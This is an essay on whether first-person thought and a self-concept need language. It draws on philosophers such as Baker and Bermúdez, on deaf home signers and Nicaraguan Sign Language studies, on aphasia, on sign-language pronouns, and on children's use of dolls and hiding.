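Baker argues in three steps that the robust stage requires language. To conceive of oneself as oneself, one needs a concept of oneself. Concepts come with language, so a child has to learn words such as "water", "ball" and "want" before she is ready for "mine". And a language requires a community, because a person alone could never be right or wrong in their use of a word. Baker imagines a Robinson Crusoe who has never had a language and says "shark" while pointing at a shark. If he later says "shark" while pointing at a dolphin, nothing determines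 whether he has made a mistake or whether his word covered both animals all along.

Baker's conclusion depends mostly on the second step, which she does little to defend here. She writes that she takes concepts to be inextricably linked to language, which is what her opponents deny. The Crusoe example doesn't justify the step, because a person can discover her mistakes without words. A toddler who tries to squeeze through a door that is too narrow finds out that she was wrong about her own size. A home signer also isn't isolated as Crusoe is, since her family will sometimes bring her the wrong thing and she can show them the mistake.

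Baker's point about double "I" sentences is harder to dismiss. A person may need some idea of what a thought is, as well as of who is having it, to be glad that they have friends or to wonder whether they are mistaken. It isn't obvious how anyone could get the idea of a thought from touch, movement or being looked at. Whether people can get it without a language is partly an empirical question.

### Bermúdez's circle

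If first-person thought required the word "I", it would be hard to see how anyone could learn the word. In *The Paradox of Self-Consciousness* (1998), Bermúdez uses this problem to argue that some self-awareness must come before the pronoun.

1. "I" refers to whoever produces it. But mastering the word takes more than producing it in line with this rule, because a competent speaker also knows that they themselves are the one producing it.
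2. "I am the one producing this word" is already a first-person thought.
3. A theory that explains first-person thought by mastery of "I" therefore assumes what it sets out to explain.
4. A child who is learning the word faces the same circle. She needs first-person thoughts to master "I", and if she needed "I" to have such thoughts, she could never begin.
5. Children do learn "I", so there must be a form of first-person awareness that doesn't depend on it.
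6. This earlier form is nonconceptual, meaning that a child can be in such a state without having the concepts that an adult would use to describe it.

People are often in mental states that represent things they have no concept of. Someone can see a precise shade of green without having a concept of that shade. Similarly, a baby could perceive that a rattle is within its reach without having a concept of itself. Bermúdez thinks perception and proprioception supply many such states, and that a child can build first-person thoughts from them.

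One natural objection to the fourth step is that children are born with whatever they need. Bermúdez replies that theories of inborn grammar won't help, because they explain how words combine, not how a child learns what "I" means. The philosopher Hugh Mellor argued instead that a hungry animal can have beliefs about itself without any inner representation of itself, much as Perry's man in the bar could reach for his beer. He thought people could simply learn the habit of using "I" to express such beliefs. Bermúdez doesn't think this account succeeds, and he asks whether it can distinguish a belief that is really about oneself from one that only happens to be, like Perry's belief about the shopper with the torn sack.

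The argument is convincing against anyone who thinks that learning a pronoun creates self-consciousness from nothing. But it concerns the word "I", and a child has a great deal of language before she masters that word. She might first think of herself as herself by using her own name or saying "mine". The thought and the word may also develop together gradually, as people can learn a game's aim and its rules at the same time. Bermúdez objects that this mutual dependence leaves the child no first step. It is fair to ask for one, though a child who half understands both could still take many small steps after the first.

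The argument also does not show that full first-person thought can exist without language. Bermúdez himself links having concepts to having a language, so on his view adult first-person thoughts develop from a baby's nonconceptual states. Baker's rudimentary stage is nonconceptual too, which makes their views closer than one might expect. They differ mainly over whether the earlier states count as self-consciousness.

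*Self-concernment without self-reference* argues that self-consciousness requires a concept of oneself. It relies on Gareth Evans's principle that anyone who has a concept can combine it freely with their other concepts. Someone who can think "I am hungry" and "Mother is tired" should also be able to think "I am tired" and "Mother is hungry". A baby whose body only registers hunger may not be able to do this. The paper treats it as an open empirical question whether infants and other creatures without language knowingly refer to themselves. That seems right, and it means that philosophers can't settle the matter for adults without language by argument alone.

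### Learning to tell one's own past

Language might matter less for having the thought "I" than for how much of one's life the thought covers. Schechtman (2026) argues in *Defending the narrative self* that people become mature selves by learning, through conversation, to tell their own story. She draws on the psychologist Robyn Fivush, who separates remembering an event from remembering it as part of one's own life. Infants and many animals can remember what happened, where and when. Fivush thinks that only humans link such memories into a personal history, and that they have to be taught to do so.

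The teaching often happens at bedtime. A child says "strawberries", and the parent reminds her where they bought them and that she wouldn't share them with her brother, who was sad until she said sorry. The parent then asks whether she would like strawberries on her birthday cake. In this way the parent connects a single taste to the past, the future and other people's feelings. Fivush traces the result in Katherine Nelson's analysis of recordings of a two-year-old called Emily, who talked with her parents at bedtime and then to herself in her cot. Over 15 months, Emily went from describing single short events to longer ones and the routines they belonged to, and she mentioned thoughts and feelings more often.

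The recordings can't show how much of this change was in Emily's memory and how much was in her speech. A two-year-old whose sentences are getting longer will tell longer stories whatever she remembers. If Fivush is right, though, people who grow up without conversation should have memories but little sense that those memories form a continuous life. The recollections of two deaf men from the nineteenth century seem to contradict this.

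### Two boys who wondered about the sky

Melville Ballard lost his hearing in infancy and later taught at the National College for deaf students in Washington. William James quoted his memories at length in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). As a boy, Ballard communicated with his parents and brothers by gestures, mostly about household matters, and he didn't start school until he was nearly eleven. He recalled that at eight or nine, while riding through the country with his father, he began to ask himself where the world had come from. When they passed a huge old stump, he wondered if the first man could have risen out of it, but decided this was absurd because the stump was the remains of a tree that must itself have grown from something small. He supposed that the sun went into a hole in the west and travelled back through a great tube in the earth.

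James published the recollections of a second man, Theophilus d'Estrella, as "Thought Before Language" in 1892. D'Estrella was born deaf in San Francisco, lost his mother when he was small and went to school at about nine. He recalled believing that a strong man behind the hills threw the sun up each morning and caught it each evening. The moon interested him most. He gestured to it and thought he saw it smile or frown. He noticed that his guardian beat him more often when the moon was out, and suspected the moon of reporting his misdeeds. He eventually decided that the moon was his mother, because he had never seen it while she was alive.

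James used Ballard's and d'Estrella's memories as evidence that abstract thought doesn't require words. Others thought that untaught deaf people were incapable of it. *On Thought without Words, and the Relation of Words to Thought* held that the deaf person without instruction "sees everything, but understands nothing", which is hard to reconcile with the two men's memories. But James wasn't asking about self-consciousness, and a boy can wonder about the sun without thinking about himself. James similarly argues in the same chapter of the *Principles* that a mind can know an object without also thinking that it knows it.

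A few of the memories do concern the boys themselves. Ballard says he was so bewildered by his inability to understand the origin of the universe that he put the subject aside and returned to it later. If this is accurate, he had noticed a limit of his own mind. D'Estrella thought about someone who watched *him*, disapproved of what *he* had done and told other people. His gestures to the moon are also a fairly good example of the inner conversation that Mead thought required a language. He also compared two periods of his life, the years with his mother and the years with the moon, which is more of a personal history than one would expect from Fivush's account.

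Both men's accounts are hard to rely on because they wrote in fluent English, decades after learning it. In his *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein asked how Ballard could be sure that he had correctly translated his wordless thought into words. He called such recollections a "queer memory phenomenon" and didn't know what to conclude from them. Ballard may have felt puzzled at the sight of a stump when he was eight and supplied the argument as an adult. He also mentions things he knew because his mother told him, such as her attempt to explain that a dead uncle would wake again, and nobody can tell how many of his other memories were shaped by similar conversations.

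This is a good reason not to rely on the wording, but a weaker reason to reject the memories entirely. D'Estrella's theory about the moon would be an odd thing for an educated adult to invent, and it fits the circumstances of a beaten and motherless child. However, the "I" in these memories is the part most likely to have been added later, because almost every sentence a person writes in English about their own past uses it. Both boys could also communicate with the people around them through gestures, and Ballard could ask his brothers where thunder came from.

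### Ildefonso

An account by someone who knew an adult before he had a language avoids some of these difficulties. Susan Schaller, a sign language interpreter, met a deaf Mexican man of 27 in a class in Los Angeles in the late 1970s. She calls him Ildefonso in *A Man Without Words* (1991). He watched her intently and copied every sign she made, even when she was asking him a question. He apparently didn't know that the movements stood for anything.

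Schaller eventually stopped trying to talk to Ildefonso. She taught the sign for "cat" to an imaginary pupil in an empty chair, then sat in the chair and played the pupil, who gradually understood. After days of this, Ildefonso suddenly understood too. He pointed at one thing after another, demanding the sign for each, and then wept. Watching both sides of an exchange may have helped him, much as Mead would have predicted. When Schaller addressed him, he saw only a gesture to copy, but from outside he could see what a gesture did to the person who received it.

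Before that day, Ildefonso had already crossed a border, found work and learned to avoid the immigration authorities. Some years later, he introduced Schaller to a group of deaf friends who still had no language. They took turns acting out stories for each other, including their own encounters with the border patrol. Someone who acts out how he hid from an officer last year is representing himself in a situation that nothing in the room has prompted. This comes close to meeting the test for a self-concept. It is also better evidence than a memory written down in English, because the performers had no language that could have changed how they remembered the events.

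Still, this is one observer's account of a few men whom nobody had tested. An actor can also mime an escape without thinking of himself as the man who escaped, though that is hard to believe of someone showing his friends how he got caught. According to Schaller, Ildefonso was reluctant to talk about his life before language, so he adds little to what Ballard and d'Estrella tell us about how such thinking feels. His friends also communicated with each other all evening. Their case shows that people may not need a *language* to have a self-concept with a past, but not that they could do without communication.

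### Predicting what someone else believes

The controlled studies mostly concern what people understand about other minds rather than about themselves. In the usual test, a character puts something away and leaves, and another character moves it. The participant predicts where the first character will look for it. Most hearing children get this right from the age of about four or five, because by then they understand that someone can believe something that is no longer true.

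These tests are relevant to thinking "I" because one of Baker's double sentences, such as "I thought it was under the bed, but I was wrong", can require a person to attribute a false belief to themselves. Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington showed in 1988 that children find this about as hard as attributing one to somebody else. Three-year-olds who open a sweet box and find pencils tend to say, when asked, that they had thought all along it held pencils. So a person who can't understand others' false beliefs probably has trouble understanding their own past mistakes too, although this is an inference from hearing children.

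Nicaragua gave researchers an unusual chance to study the role of language. Until the late 1970s, most deaf people there grew up apart from one another, with only home sign. New schools in Managua then brought deaf children together, and they developed a sign language that each new group of pupils made richer. In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) compared eight people who had learned the language in its first years, aged about 27 on average, with ten from later groups, aged about 17. Participants saw a story in pictures and chose the picture that completed it, so they needed little language to answer.

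The younger signers did much better on the false-belief task, even though the older ones had ten more years' experience of other people. The older signers also used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. When Pyers and Senghas tested the signers again about two years later, some of the older ones had learned more of these signs, and they also did better on the task. With so few participants and no random assignment, the study can't rule out other causes, such as more time spent in company. But the improvement is hard to attribute to age, since these adults were in their late twenties.

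Gary Morgan and Judy Kegl reported a related result in 2006 with 22 Nicaraguan signers aged 7 to 39. Those first exposed to sign language before age ten did better on false-belief tests than those exposed later. The gap was smaller when participants retold a cartoon, because late learners could also describe what the characters wanted or were trying to do. People who fail a formal test about other minds may therefore still follow them quite well in a story.

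In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding in the Absence of Linguistic Input*, Deanna Gagne and Marie Coppola (2017) compared a handful of deaf Nicaraguan adults who had only home sign and had never joined a deaf community with early users of Nicaraguan Sign Language and with hearing Spanish speakers who had little schooling. The home signers did as well as the other groups at working out what another person could see and how a thing looked from where that person sat. They also passed a test in which someone photographs an object, the object moves, and the participant has to say where it will appear in the print. But they failed the false-belief tasks, even when the researchers had reduced the need for language as far as they could.

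The photograph test has nearly the same structure as the false-belief test. In both, something represents a situation that has since changed, so a home signer who passes the photograph test but fails the false-belief test isn't simply confused by pictures or by being tested. But some people in both comparison groups also failed the false-belief tasks, so schooling or familiarity with this sort of question probably plays a part. The results don't establish that these home signers have no idea that people can be mistaken. Adults who have bargained, worked and kept secrets for decades may know this in practice but be unable to apply it to a story about strangers.

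The visual tasks give better evidence than the rest of the study that home signers can think in the first person. Musholt holds that people need an explicit representation of themselves only when they know that others have a different perspective on the world. Home signers do know that others can see different things than they do. They can presumably think that a cup is visible from here and hidden from over there, and nothing in these results suggests that they confuse the two positions.

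### Deafness is not the cause

Deafness itself doesn't cause these difficulties. Deaf children whose parents sign are exposed to a full language from birth, and learn it at about the same ages as hearing children learn to speak. But most deaf children have hearing parents, who usually can't sign when the child is born. Nearly all of these children start to sign late, and many have few people at home with whom they can discuss things that can't be seen. Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal reported in 1995 that only 35 per cent of 26 deaf children aged 8 to 13 passed a false-belief test that most hearing children pass by age five.

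In *Language and Theory of Mind* (2007), Brenda Schick, Peter de Villiers, Jill de Villiers and Robert Hoffmeister separated the effects of deafness from those of late language. They tested 176 deaf children aged from nearly four to just over eight, some with deaf parents and some with hearing parents, and 42 hearing children. The deaf children of deaf parents did as well on theory-of-mind tasks as hearing children of the same age. Those with hearing parents were behind, whether they used American Sign Language or spoken English. Children did better if they had larger vocabularies or understood sentences such as "She said that she bought a cake", in which one sentence sits inside another. Both links held even on tasks that required little language.

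Sentences of that kind have the same structure as Baker's. "I thought that I was lost" puts a thought about oneself inside a report about oneself. Perhaps children acquire the idea of a mistaken thought by learning how to express one. But parents who can say such things to their children also talk to them more about what people think and feel, so we can't tell from a correlation whether the grammar or the talk helps children acquire the idea.

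The gap between hearing children and deaf children from hearing families seems to appear early. Marek Meristo and colleagues (2012) recorded where infants aged 17 to 26 months looked while a cartoon character searched for something. When the character was wrong about where it was, hearing infants looked ahead to the place the character believed it to be more often than deaf infants from hearing families did. The two groups did about equally well when the character's belief was true. Few infants that age can talk about beliefs, so if the result holds up, taking part in conversation begins to matter before a child has the sentences to describe a thought.

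### People who lose their language

Adults with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can often still reason about false beliefs, which home signers find hard. In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal described a man known as S.A. who could no longer produce sentences, or reliably tell from a sentence such as "The lion killed the man" who had killed whom. Yet he solved problems about false beliefs when the researchers explained them with single words and simple materials. Ian Apperly and colleagues found in 2006 that another patient, P.H., whose grammar was also severely impaired, could even work out what one person believed about another person's belief. So adults don't need grammar to think about beliefs, even if children need it to learn how. But both men still understood many single words, so neither had lost language entirely.

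André Roch Lecours and Yves Joanette (1980) described a man whose losses were broader but temporary. Brother John, a monk with epilepsy, had spells in which he could neither speak nor understand speech, and he reported that his inner speech disappeared too. During one spell he was on a train to an unfamiliar town in Switzerland. He got off at the right station with his luggage and found a hotel. In the restaurant he pointed at a line on the menu that he couldn't read, hoping for something he liked, but got a dish he disliked. He went to bed, and when his language had returned he explained himself to the woman at the desk.

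Brother John evidently still knew where he was going and that he needed a bed, and he later remembered the evening as something that had happened to him. This is stronger evidence about the self-concept than a laboratory task provides, because he had to act for hours on plans that no sensation could have supplied. The only evidence that his inner speech had gone completely is his own report, though his actions didn't seem to require any.

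The neuroscientist Jill Bolte Taylor's experience suggests that self-awareness may depend on language. In 1996, a haemorrhage in the left side of her brain silenced her inner speech, and she recalled losing much of her sense of being a separate individual, along with many memories of her life. The psychologist Alain Morin argued in 2009 that losing inner speech damaged her self-awareness. But the haemorrhage also affected her memory and her sense of where her body ended, and either change could have had the same effect. Patients like S.A. provide better evidence, because researchers tested them while their language was impaired and found specific abilities intact.

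Aphasia therefore shows whether the ability to think about beliefs survives the loss of language, much as Ian Waterman's illness showed what survives the loss of bodily feeling. S.A. had talked about what people think for decades before he fell ill, and he could still use whatever idea of belief he had gained from those conversations without putting it into a sentence. A home signer has never had such conversations. Together, this evidence suggests that language is important for developing the ability to think about beliefs but unnecessary for using it.

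### Which "I" might need a language?

Nobody has tested the minimal self in languageless people, but it would be strange to doubt that Ildefonso felt his own hunger. It would be just as strange to doubt that his friends felt their bodies were their own, since they used them with great skill to tell stories. Those stories, and d'Estrella's beatings under the moon, also offer some evidence about the self-concept. This evidence is thin and anecdotal, but all of it suggests that people who have gestures but no shared language can think about themselves unprompted and place themselves in the past.

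Some first-person thoughts probably require language and others don't. Ildefonso's friends were guided by a thought such as "they are looking for me" when they hid, and there is no good reason to describe it as something less, since they could later act it out with themselves in the leading role. For "I believed it, and I was wrong", the studies give Baker real support, although they tested beliefs about other people and the failures may partly reflect unfamiliar tasks. This distinction would also explain why Bermúdez and Baker can both seem right, since Bermúdez is concerned with what a child needs to begin learning "I" and Baker with what an adult can do once she has learned it.

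Everyone this evidence covers could see, and nearly all had someone who answered at least some of their gestures. Home signers commonly point to their own chests to refer to themselves, but they seem to lack a shared way of talking about what the person they are pointing to thinks.

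## How does the body come to stand for the self?

A home signer who points to his own chest uses his body to refer to himself, but a body can play at least three roles in this.

The word "I" can refer to a body. It refers to whoever produces it, ordinarily a human being, so facts about a body make "I weigh sixty kilos" true or false. Here the body is what the speaker is talking about, or at least a large part of it, rather than a symbol of something else.

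The body can also serve as a pointer. A finger on the chest directs someone's attention to a person without resembling that person, and any other finger or a stick would work just as well.

Finally, a body or its image can stand in for a person. A photograph, a doll or an actor represents someone because its parts correspond to that person's, so if an actor playing a king limps, it means that the king limps.

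*The Locus Preservation Hypothesis* describes an experiment in which all three roles come together. Aaron Shield and Richard Meier showed deaf children photographs of themselves and asked, "Who is this?" Some children answered with their names and others by pointing to themselves. The photograph was a stand-in and the finger was a pointer, and both referred to the child through the child's body. The autistic children also answered correctly, but without the other children's smile or laugh and emphatic point.

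### How a point becomes a word

In American Sign Language (ASL), "I" is signed by pointing at one's own chest and "you" by pointing at the person addressed. Babies point from around ten months, so these two words would seem very easy for a deaf child with signing parents to learn. A hearing child, by contrast, has to learn that an arbitrary sound refers to whoever is making it.

Petitto (1983) tested this on a deaf girl with deaf parents in *From Gesture to Symbol*. Petitto filmed her for an hour about every nine weeks, from six months old to two years and three months. When the girl was nearly two, she also played games that called for pronouns, such as finding grapes hidden under a picture of a particular person. In 1987 Petitto published a fuller study with a second child.

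At 10 and 12 months, the two children pointed freely at people, things and places. Then both stopped pointing at people, including themselves, but kept pointing at objects, and their language otherwise developed normally. When they started pointing at people again, one regularly signed "you" when she meant herself, and the other sometimes did. Neither fully mastered the signs for "I" and "you" until 25 to 27 months, about the age when hearing children master the words.

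The mistake is odd if the sign is only a gesture. A girl who wants a grape points at her mother instead of herself, though she could point at the right person a year earlier. Petitto's explanation is that she had stopped treating the movement as a gesture and taken it for her name. Whoever addressed her pointed away from their own body and meant her. She was learning dozens of signs at the time, and "shoe" means shoes wherever the signer's hand is. So she ignored where the finger was pointing and used the sign like any other noun.

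The girl never used "you" for anybody else, and she showed no sign of understanding it to mean someone else when she watched two adults talking. Both observations fit this explanation well. Petitto says that if the girl had used or understood "you" in that way, it would have counted against the explanation.

A pointing gesture gets its meaning from what it points at. A name means the same thing wherever the hand points and whoever is signing. A pronoun has a fixed rule, like a name, but applying the rule requires knowing who is signing to whom. On Petitto's account, the girl went through these stages in order, and the second made her temporarily worse at something she could already do.

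Petitto concluded that language isn't simply built out of earlier gestures. *A functional approach to self-points and self-reference in a deaf signing child* (2017) disputes this with the case of Charlotte, a deaf child learning French Sign Language. Charlotte also pointed at herself early and then largely stopped. But during that period she still referred to herself by signing verbs with no subject, and later she combined verbs with points at herself. The two studies differ on where grammar comes from, but I don't think that matters much for the self.

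 Neither gives any reason to think that a child who signs "you" for "I" has confused herself with her mother.

*Are palm reversals the pronoun reversals of sign language?* reports that some signing children make this mistake between about 15 months and two years, and that 17 of 30 precocious hearing talkers made it at 20 months. *The Use of Sign Language Pronouns by Native-Signing Children with Autism* (2015) reports that autistic children who had signed from birth could all point, but tended to use names instead of pronouns. Being able to point at oneself is evidently not enough for having a word for "I", even in sign language, where the word is that same point.

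### A mouth that stands for someone else's mouth

Signers point to their own bodies, and they also use them to represent the people they are talking about. In *Body as subject* (2007), Meir, Padden and colleagues examined verbs in three sign languages and found that the body and the hands regularly represent different things. To sign "eat" in Israeli Sign Language, the signer moves a hand to the mouth twice. The hand represents the food and the signer's mouth represents the eater's. The sign is the same in "I eat", "you eat" and "she eats". So when a woman signs that her brother ate the cake, she moves her hand to her own mouth, which represents his.

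Many other verbs work the same way. Signers make "love" and "suffer" at the chest, "know" and "forget" at the temple or forehead, and "see" at the eyes. In each case the body represents the subject of the verb, whoever that is, and the hands express the rest of the verb's meaning.

The subject does have to be a living creature, or something the signer is treating as one. English speakers can say that acid ate the metal, but signers of Israeli or American Sign Language can't use "eat" for this. One signer bent his whole torso to show a girl falling over, but used only his hands for a falling bottle. (A deaf comedian did once play a golf ball with his own head, looking surprised to find itself in the air. That was the joke.)

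In some sign language verbs, the signer's body means only "I", though in others it can represent any subject. The sign for "show", for example, moves from the signer's chest towards the other person for "I show you", and back towards the chest for "you show me".

The more general use seems to come first in the history of a sign language. Al-Sayyid Bedouin Sign Language arose in a village in the Negev about seventy years before the study, and it had no verbs that worked like "show". Nine of its signers watched short films of people giving, throwing and taking things, such as a woman handing a ball to a man. In 98 of their 110 descriptions, the verb moved straight out from the signer's body or in towards it, though the signer had no part in the event and the ball had crossed the screen sideways. Israeli Sign Language also acquired its directional verbs later in its history.

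This evidence is about how verbs develop over generations, not how a child's mind develops, so it doesn't show that people think of their bodies as *somebody's* before they think of them as *mine*. Meir, Padden and colleagues (2013) also later found that such strategies compete and that the outcome differs between languages. A more modest conclusion is that people can feel their body as their own and still use it to represent someone else. A signing child has to work out when a body is being used this way.

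Hearing children also use their bodies to represent characters, and sometimes the character is the child. Morgenstern (2012), in *The Self as Other*, describes a French boy, Léonard, who told his parents about a fight at nursery school while waiting for his bath. "He said bang to David," he told them, meaning that he himself had. As he spoke, he hit out with his arm and looked at neither parent. His body represented himself as he had been a few hours earlier. Between the ages of two years three months and two years seven months, about a fifth of the words he used for himself as a subject were *il* ("he"), and he used *il* for himself only when telling a story. Morgenstern compares his storytelling with that of signers, who also look away from the listener when they take on a character.

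### Dolls, drawings and the child's own body

Letting another object stand in for one's body is harder. The psychologist Judy DeLoache discovered this difficulty by accident while studying toddlers' memory, as she recounts in Scientific American's *Mindful of Symbols*. Children watched her hide a tiny toy dog in a scale model of a room, then looked for a large dog hidden in the same place in the real room. Three-year-olds ran straight to it, but most two-and-a-half-year-olds did not know where to look, even though they remembered where the tiny dog was.

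DeLoache thinks a child who uses a model has to see it in two ways at once, as an object and as a representation of something else. To test this, she and her colleagues persuaded two-and-a-half-year-olds that a machine could shrink things. The children saw a troll doll go into a large tent, waited next door while the machine supposedly shrank the tent, and came back to a small one. They looked in the right place immediately. They believed this was the same tent, so they didn't have to treat it as standing for another one.

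A doll poses the same problem when it is supposed to stand for the child. The usual test is to put a sticker on the child and ask the child to put another in the same place on the doll. To do this, a child first needs a reasonable map of their own body. Brownell and colleagues found that toddlers' maps are poor, using a task in which children copied sticker placements from an adult to themselves. In *Young Children's Ability to Use Two-Dimensional and Three-Dimensional Symbols to Show Placements* (Lytle, London and Bruck, 2015), 85 older children copied in the other direction, from their own bodies to a doll, a line drawing or the researcher.

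| Age | From | To | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | Adult | Own body | 19% |
| 30 months | Adult | Own body | 35% |
| 32 months | Own body | Doll | 40% |
| 3 years | Own body | Doll / drawing / adult | 65% / 44% / 65% |
| 4 years | Own body | Doll / drawing / adult | 78% / 70% / 79% |
| 5 years | Own body | Doll / drawing / adult | 94% / 94% / 94% |

The figure for 32 months comes from a 1995 study by DeLoache and Donald Marzolf. The children placed an average of 1.6 out of four stickers correctly and found it just as hard to copy from the doll to themselves.

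Some of the youngest children's failures had little to do with their bodies. Fifteen of the 61 toddlers in Brownell's study often stuck the stickers on nearby objects or refused to place several of them. Excluding them raises the averages to 23 and 47 per cent. But Brownell's group also asked the toddlers to copy a fist held against the cheek, the stomach or the top of the head. The 20-month-olds copied 8 per cent of these gestures and the 30-month-olds 26 per cent, though both ages copied about three quarters of simple actions on a table, which didn't require them to find a place on their own bodies.

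This seems at odds with a finding in *Learning an Embodied Visual Language* that half of 12-month-olds and 90 per cent of 18-month-olds copy an action that an adult does to her own body, such as patting her head. A baby who has often patted its head probably needs only to recognise the action, whereas putting a fist on the forearm is not part of any familiar game.

It is less clear why dolls are difficult. Smith (1999), in *Young Children's Use of Dolls to Represent Themselves*, found that young children could copy a sticker from one doll to another, or from one person to another, but had surprising trouble copying one between a person and a doll. Smith attributes this to the change of category rather than a lack of physical resemblance. But the three-year-olds Lytle and colleagues tested did no better with the adult than with the doll, which suggests that matching any two bodies is hard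 at that age. The same children could point to a named part, such as the foot, 91 per cent of the time, so the obstacle isn't knowing the parts.

Most children recognise themselves in mirrors by age two and say "I" or "me" soon afterwards, but they can't reliably use a doll as a model of themselves until about a year later. Whatever the reason for this delay, a self-concept therefore doesn't depend on being able to use an object to stand for one's body.

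### Hiding behind one's hands

Small children often hide by covering their eyes. *Why do children hide by covering their eyes?* (Jarrett, 2012) describes experiments on this by James Russell and his colleagues at Cambridge. Nearly all the three- and four-year-olds they tested thought they were hidden when they wore an eye mask, and most thought that an adult in a mask was hidden from the researcher, even though the researcher could see. Yet the children agreed that the masked person's head and body were visible. These findings suggest that the obvious explanation, that children can't see anyone and so assume nobody can see them, is wrong.

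So for these children there is a "me" that can be out of sight while the body is in plain view. A natural guess is that they think of this "me" as being in or behind the eyes. Russell's group used mirrored goggles that let the child see out to test whether children thought they were invisible because they couldn't see or because their eyes were concealed. Only seven of 37 children understood how the goggles worked, but six of those seven thought they were invisible while wearing them.

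Another experiment counts against the idea that the self is in the eyes. Many children said they were hidden when they looked away from a researcher who was looking straight at them, even though their eyes were open and uncovered. They also said the researcher was hidden when the researcher looked away. If seeing someone's eyes were enough to see the person, these children should have said that the person was visible. They seem to think that seeing a person requires eye contact.

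In *Preschoolers' mutualistic conception of seeing is related to their knowledge of the pronoun "each other"* (2015), Moll, Arellano and colleagues asked sixteen three-year-olds about dolls whose eyes the experimenter was covering with her hand. The children said they could "look at" the doll 94 per cent of the time, but "see" it only 58 per cent of the time. With toy trucks, houses and clocks, they said they could "see" the object 94 per cent of the time, even when a hand covered the headlights or windows. Moll and colleagues think that for a young child, seeing a person is a bit like giving them something, in that it succeeds only if the other person takes part.

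USC Dornsife's *Young children are terrible at hiding* reports that children also deny that they can hear someone whose ears are covered, or speak to someone whose mouth is covered. These answers would make sense if children think of a person as someone who can respond through the channel in question, but are hard to explain by a belief that people live behind their eyes.

Part of this may reflect how people use words. Adults talk of "seeing" a doctor or a friend, which requires both people to be there, and in peekaboo they ask where the child has gone whenever a hand covers the child's eyes. Children's answers also shift easily, since those who had first answered questions about toy trucks were more willing to say they could see the dolls. These results are better evidence of what three-year-olds think seeing is than of where they think they are.

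If a person is someone you can be in contact with, sight shouldn't be essential. According to SciTechDaily, Russell's group speculated that skin contact might play the same role for children born blind as eye contact does for sighted children. If so, a blind three-year-old might think she was hidden from her father until he touched her, even while he was talking to her, and researchers could easily test this by asking her.

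### Lacan's mirror

The best-known theory of how an image comes to stand for the self is by the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who first presented it in 1936 and published its most famous version in 1949. Lacan describes an infant between six and eighteen months old who can barely stand and whose movements are still clumsy and disconnected. In the mirror, the infant sees a complete, upright figure, greets it with delight, and takes it to be itself. But the figure is more unified than anything the infant feels from within, so the "I" begins as an identification with something outside. Lacan thinks that people never manage to coincide with this figure, even as adults.

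Taken literally, Lacan's mirror-stage theory is false. Clear mirrors were rare for most of human history, and the Biami adults who were alarmed by Carpenter's mirror had already developed a sense of self without one. Blind children do too, and some learn to use "I" at the usual age. Lacan also dates the stage too early, and children who have just begun to recognise themselves are often more embarrassed than jubilant.

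Lacan's defenders can say that the mirror was never essential to his theory. He later put more weight on the moment when the child turns from the mirror to look at the adult holding them, and on this reading other people can play the mirror's role. The Biami are then no longer a counterexample, but the theory becomes difficult to test, because every child who survives has had other people around. It also becomes hard to distinguish from Mead's theory or Reddy's.

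Lacan was right that the body a person feels differs from the body other people perceive, and that a child needs something outside itself to connect the two. But he wrongly assumed that the child has to see it. Another person's body can serve, because it has the same layout as the child's own and the child can touch it.

### "I" and "you" by touch

In tactile signing, the receiver's hands rest on the signer's and move with them. Suppose Ana and Ben are both deafblind and use ASL this way. Ana is hungry and wonders whether Ben is. She signs "I" by pointing to her chest, and Ben feels her hand come to rest there. She then draws her hand down her chest to sign "hungry". To sign "you", she points towards Ben, and he feels his own hand carried back until it stops at or near his chest. She signs "hungry" on her own chest again, but this time her chest stands for Ben's. She adds a sign to mark the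 question because Ben can't see her raise her eyebrows.

When Ben answers, he slides his hands under Ana's. Both of them can feel that "I" now refers to him because, at least in this arrangement, the speaker's hands are underneath. Hearing children have to tell from voices who is speaking.

Absent people are harder to refer to by touch than "I" and "you", whose bodies are both within reach. Sighted signers give each person in a story a place in the air and then point back to it. An empty place is hard to find again by touch. In 2002 David Quinto-Pozos compared stories told by two sighted deaf signers and two deafblind ones, and found that the deafblind signers avoided this kind of pointing and used names or other signs instead.

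Protactile goes further. DeafBlind people in Seattle, led by aj granda and Jelica Nuccio, began to develop it around 2007. Partners sit close enough for their legs to touch, and the listener keeps a hand on the speaker, replying constantly with taps and squeezes. Speakers also express much of what they say on the listener's body instead of in the air. Ana might press Ben's hand to her chest for "I" and touch his chest for "you". To tell him how she slipped on the stairs, she might walk two fingers up his forearm and let them slide. The linguists Terra Edwards and Diane Brentari have described how speakers also prompt listeners to hold a hand or arm in a particular shape, which becomes part of the description.

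Suppose Ana wants to tell Ben how a stranger grabbed her shoulder, and shows him by grabbing his. Ben can't be mistaken about whose shoulder he feels, but he still has to understand that it represents Ana's. A feeling in one's own body can thus be about somebody else, just as a signer's mouth can represent her brother's. The example clearly shows the difference between feeling a body as one's own and using it to think of someone.

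Most of this research concerns adults, many of whom learned to sign when they could still see. It doesn't show how a small child would learn "I" and "you" by touch alone. Petitto's girl copied the movement she saw, a finger pointing away from the signer, and so pointed at her mother when she meant herself. A deafblind child might instead copy the place where the touch landed, which is the child's own chest. A child who had mistaken "you" for a name would then sign "I" correctly by accident. An observer could detect the mistake only by checking whether the child understood the same sign on somebody else's chest.

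### Van Dijk's shared movements

The Dutch educator Jan van Dijk worked with deafblind children at Sint-Michielsgestel from the 1960s. Many of their mothers had caught rubella during pregnancy. Some of the children rocked or flicked their fingers for hours and took little interest in people. Van Dijk thought teaching them signs straight away would be useless because they had nothing for the signs to refer to, so he started with movement.

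The teacher sits with the child against their body and joins in with whatever the child is doing, such as rocking, then stops. If the child pushes back or leans forward, the teacher takes this as a request and starts to rock again. After many repetitions, the child learns that a small movement of its own can make another person move. In the next phase, the two crawl, walk or climb together in a fixed order, at first in full contact and later side by side, so that the child gradually goes from being carried along by the teacher's movement to following it.

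The teacher turns to the layout of the body only after this. The child feels that the teacher has raised an arm, and raises its own. It finds the teacher's knee and then its own. Once the child can match a living partner, the teacher replaces the partner with a doll or a jointed figure, which the child explores by hand before taking the same position. Simpler models of clay or bent wire follow, along with stick drawings for children with some sight. Van Dijk called this stage "nonrepresentational reference" because the child is only indicating correspondences, not yet using one thing to tell somebody about another.

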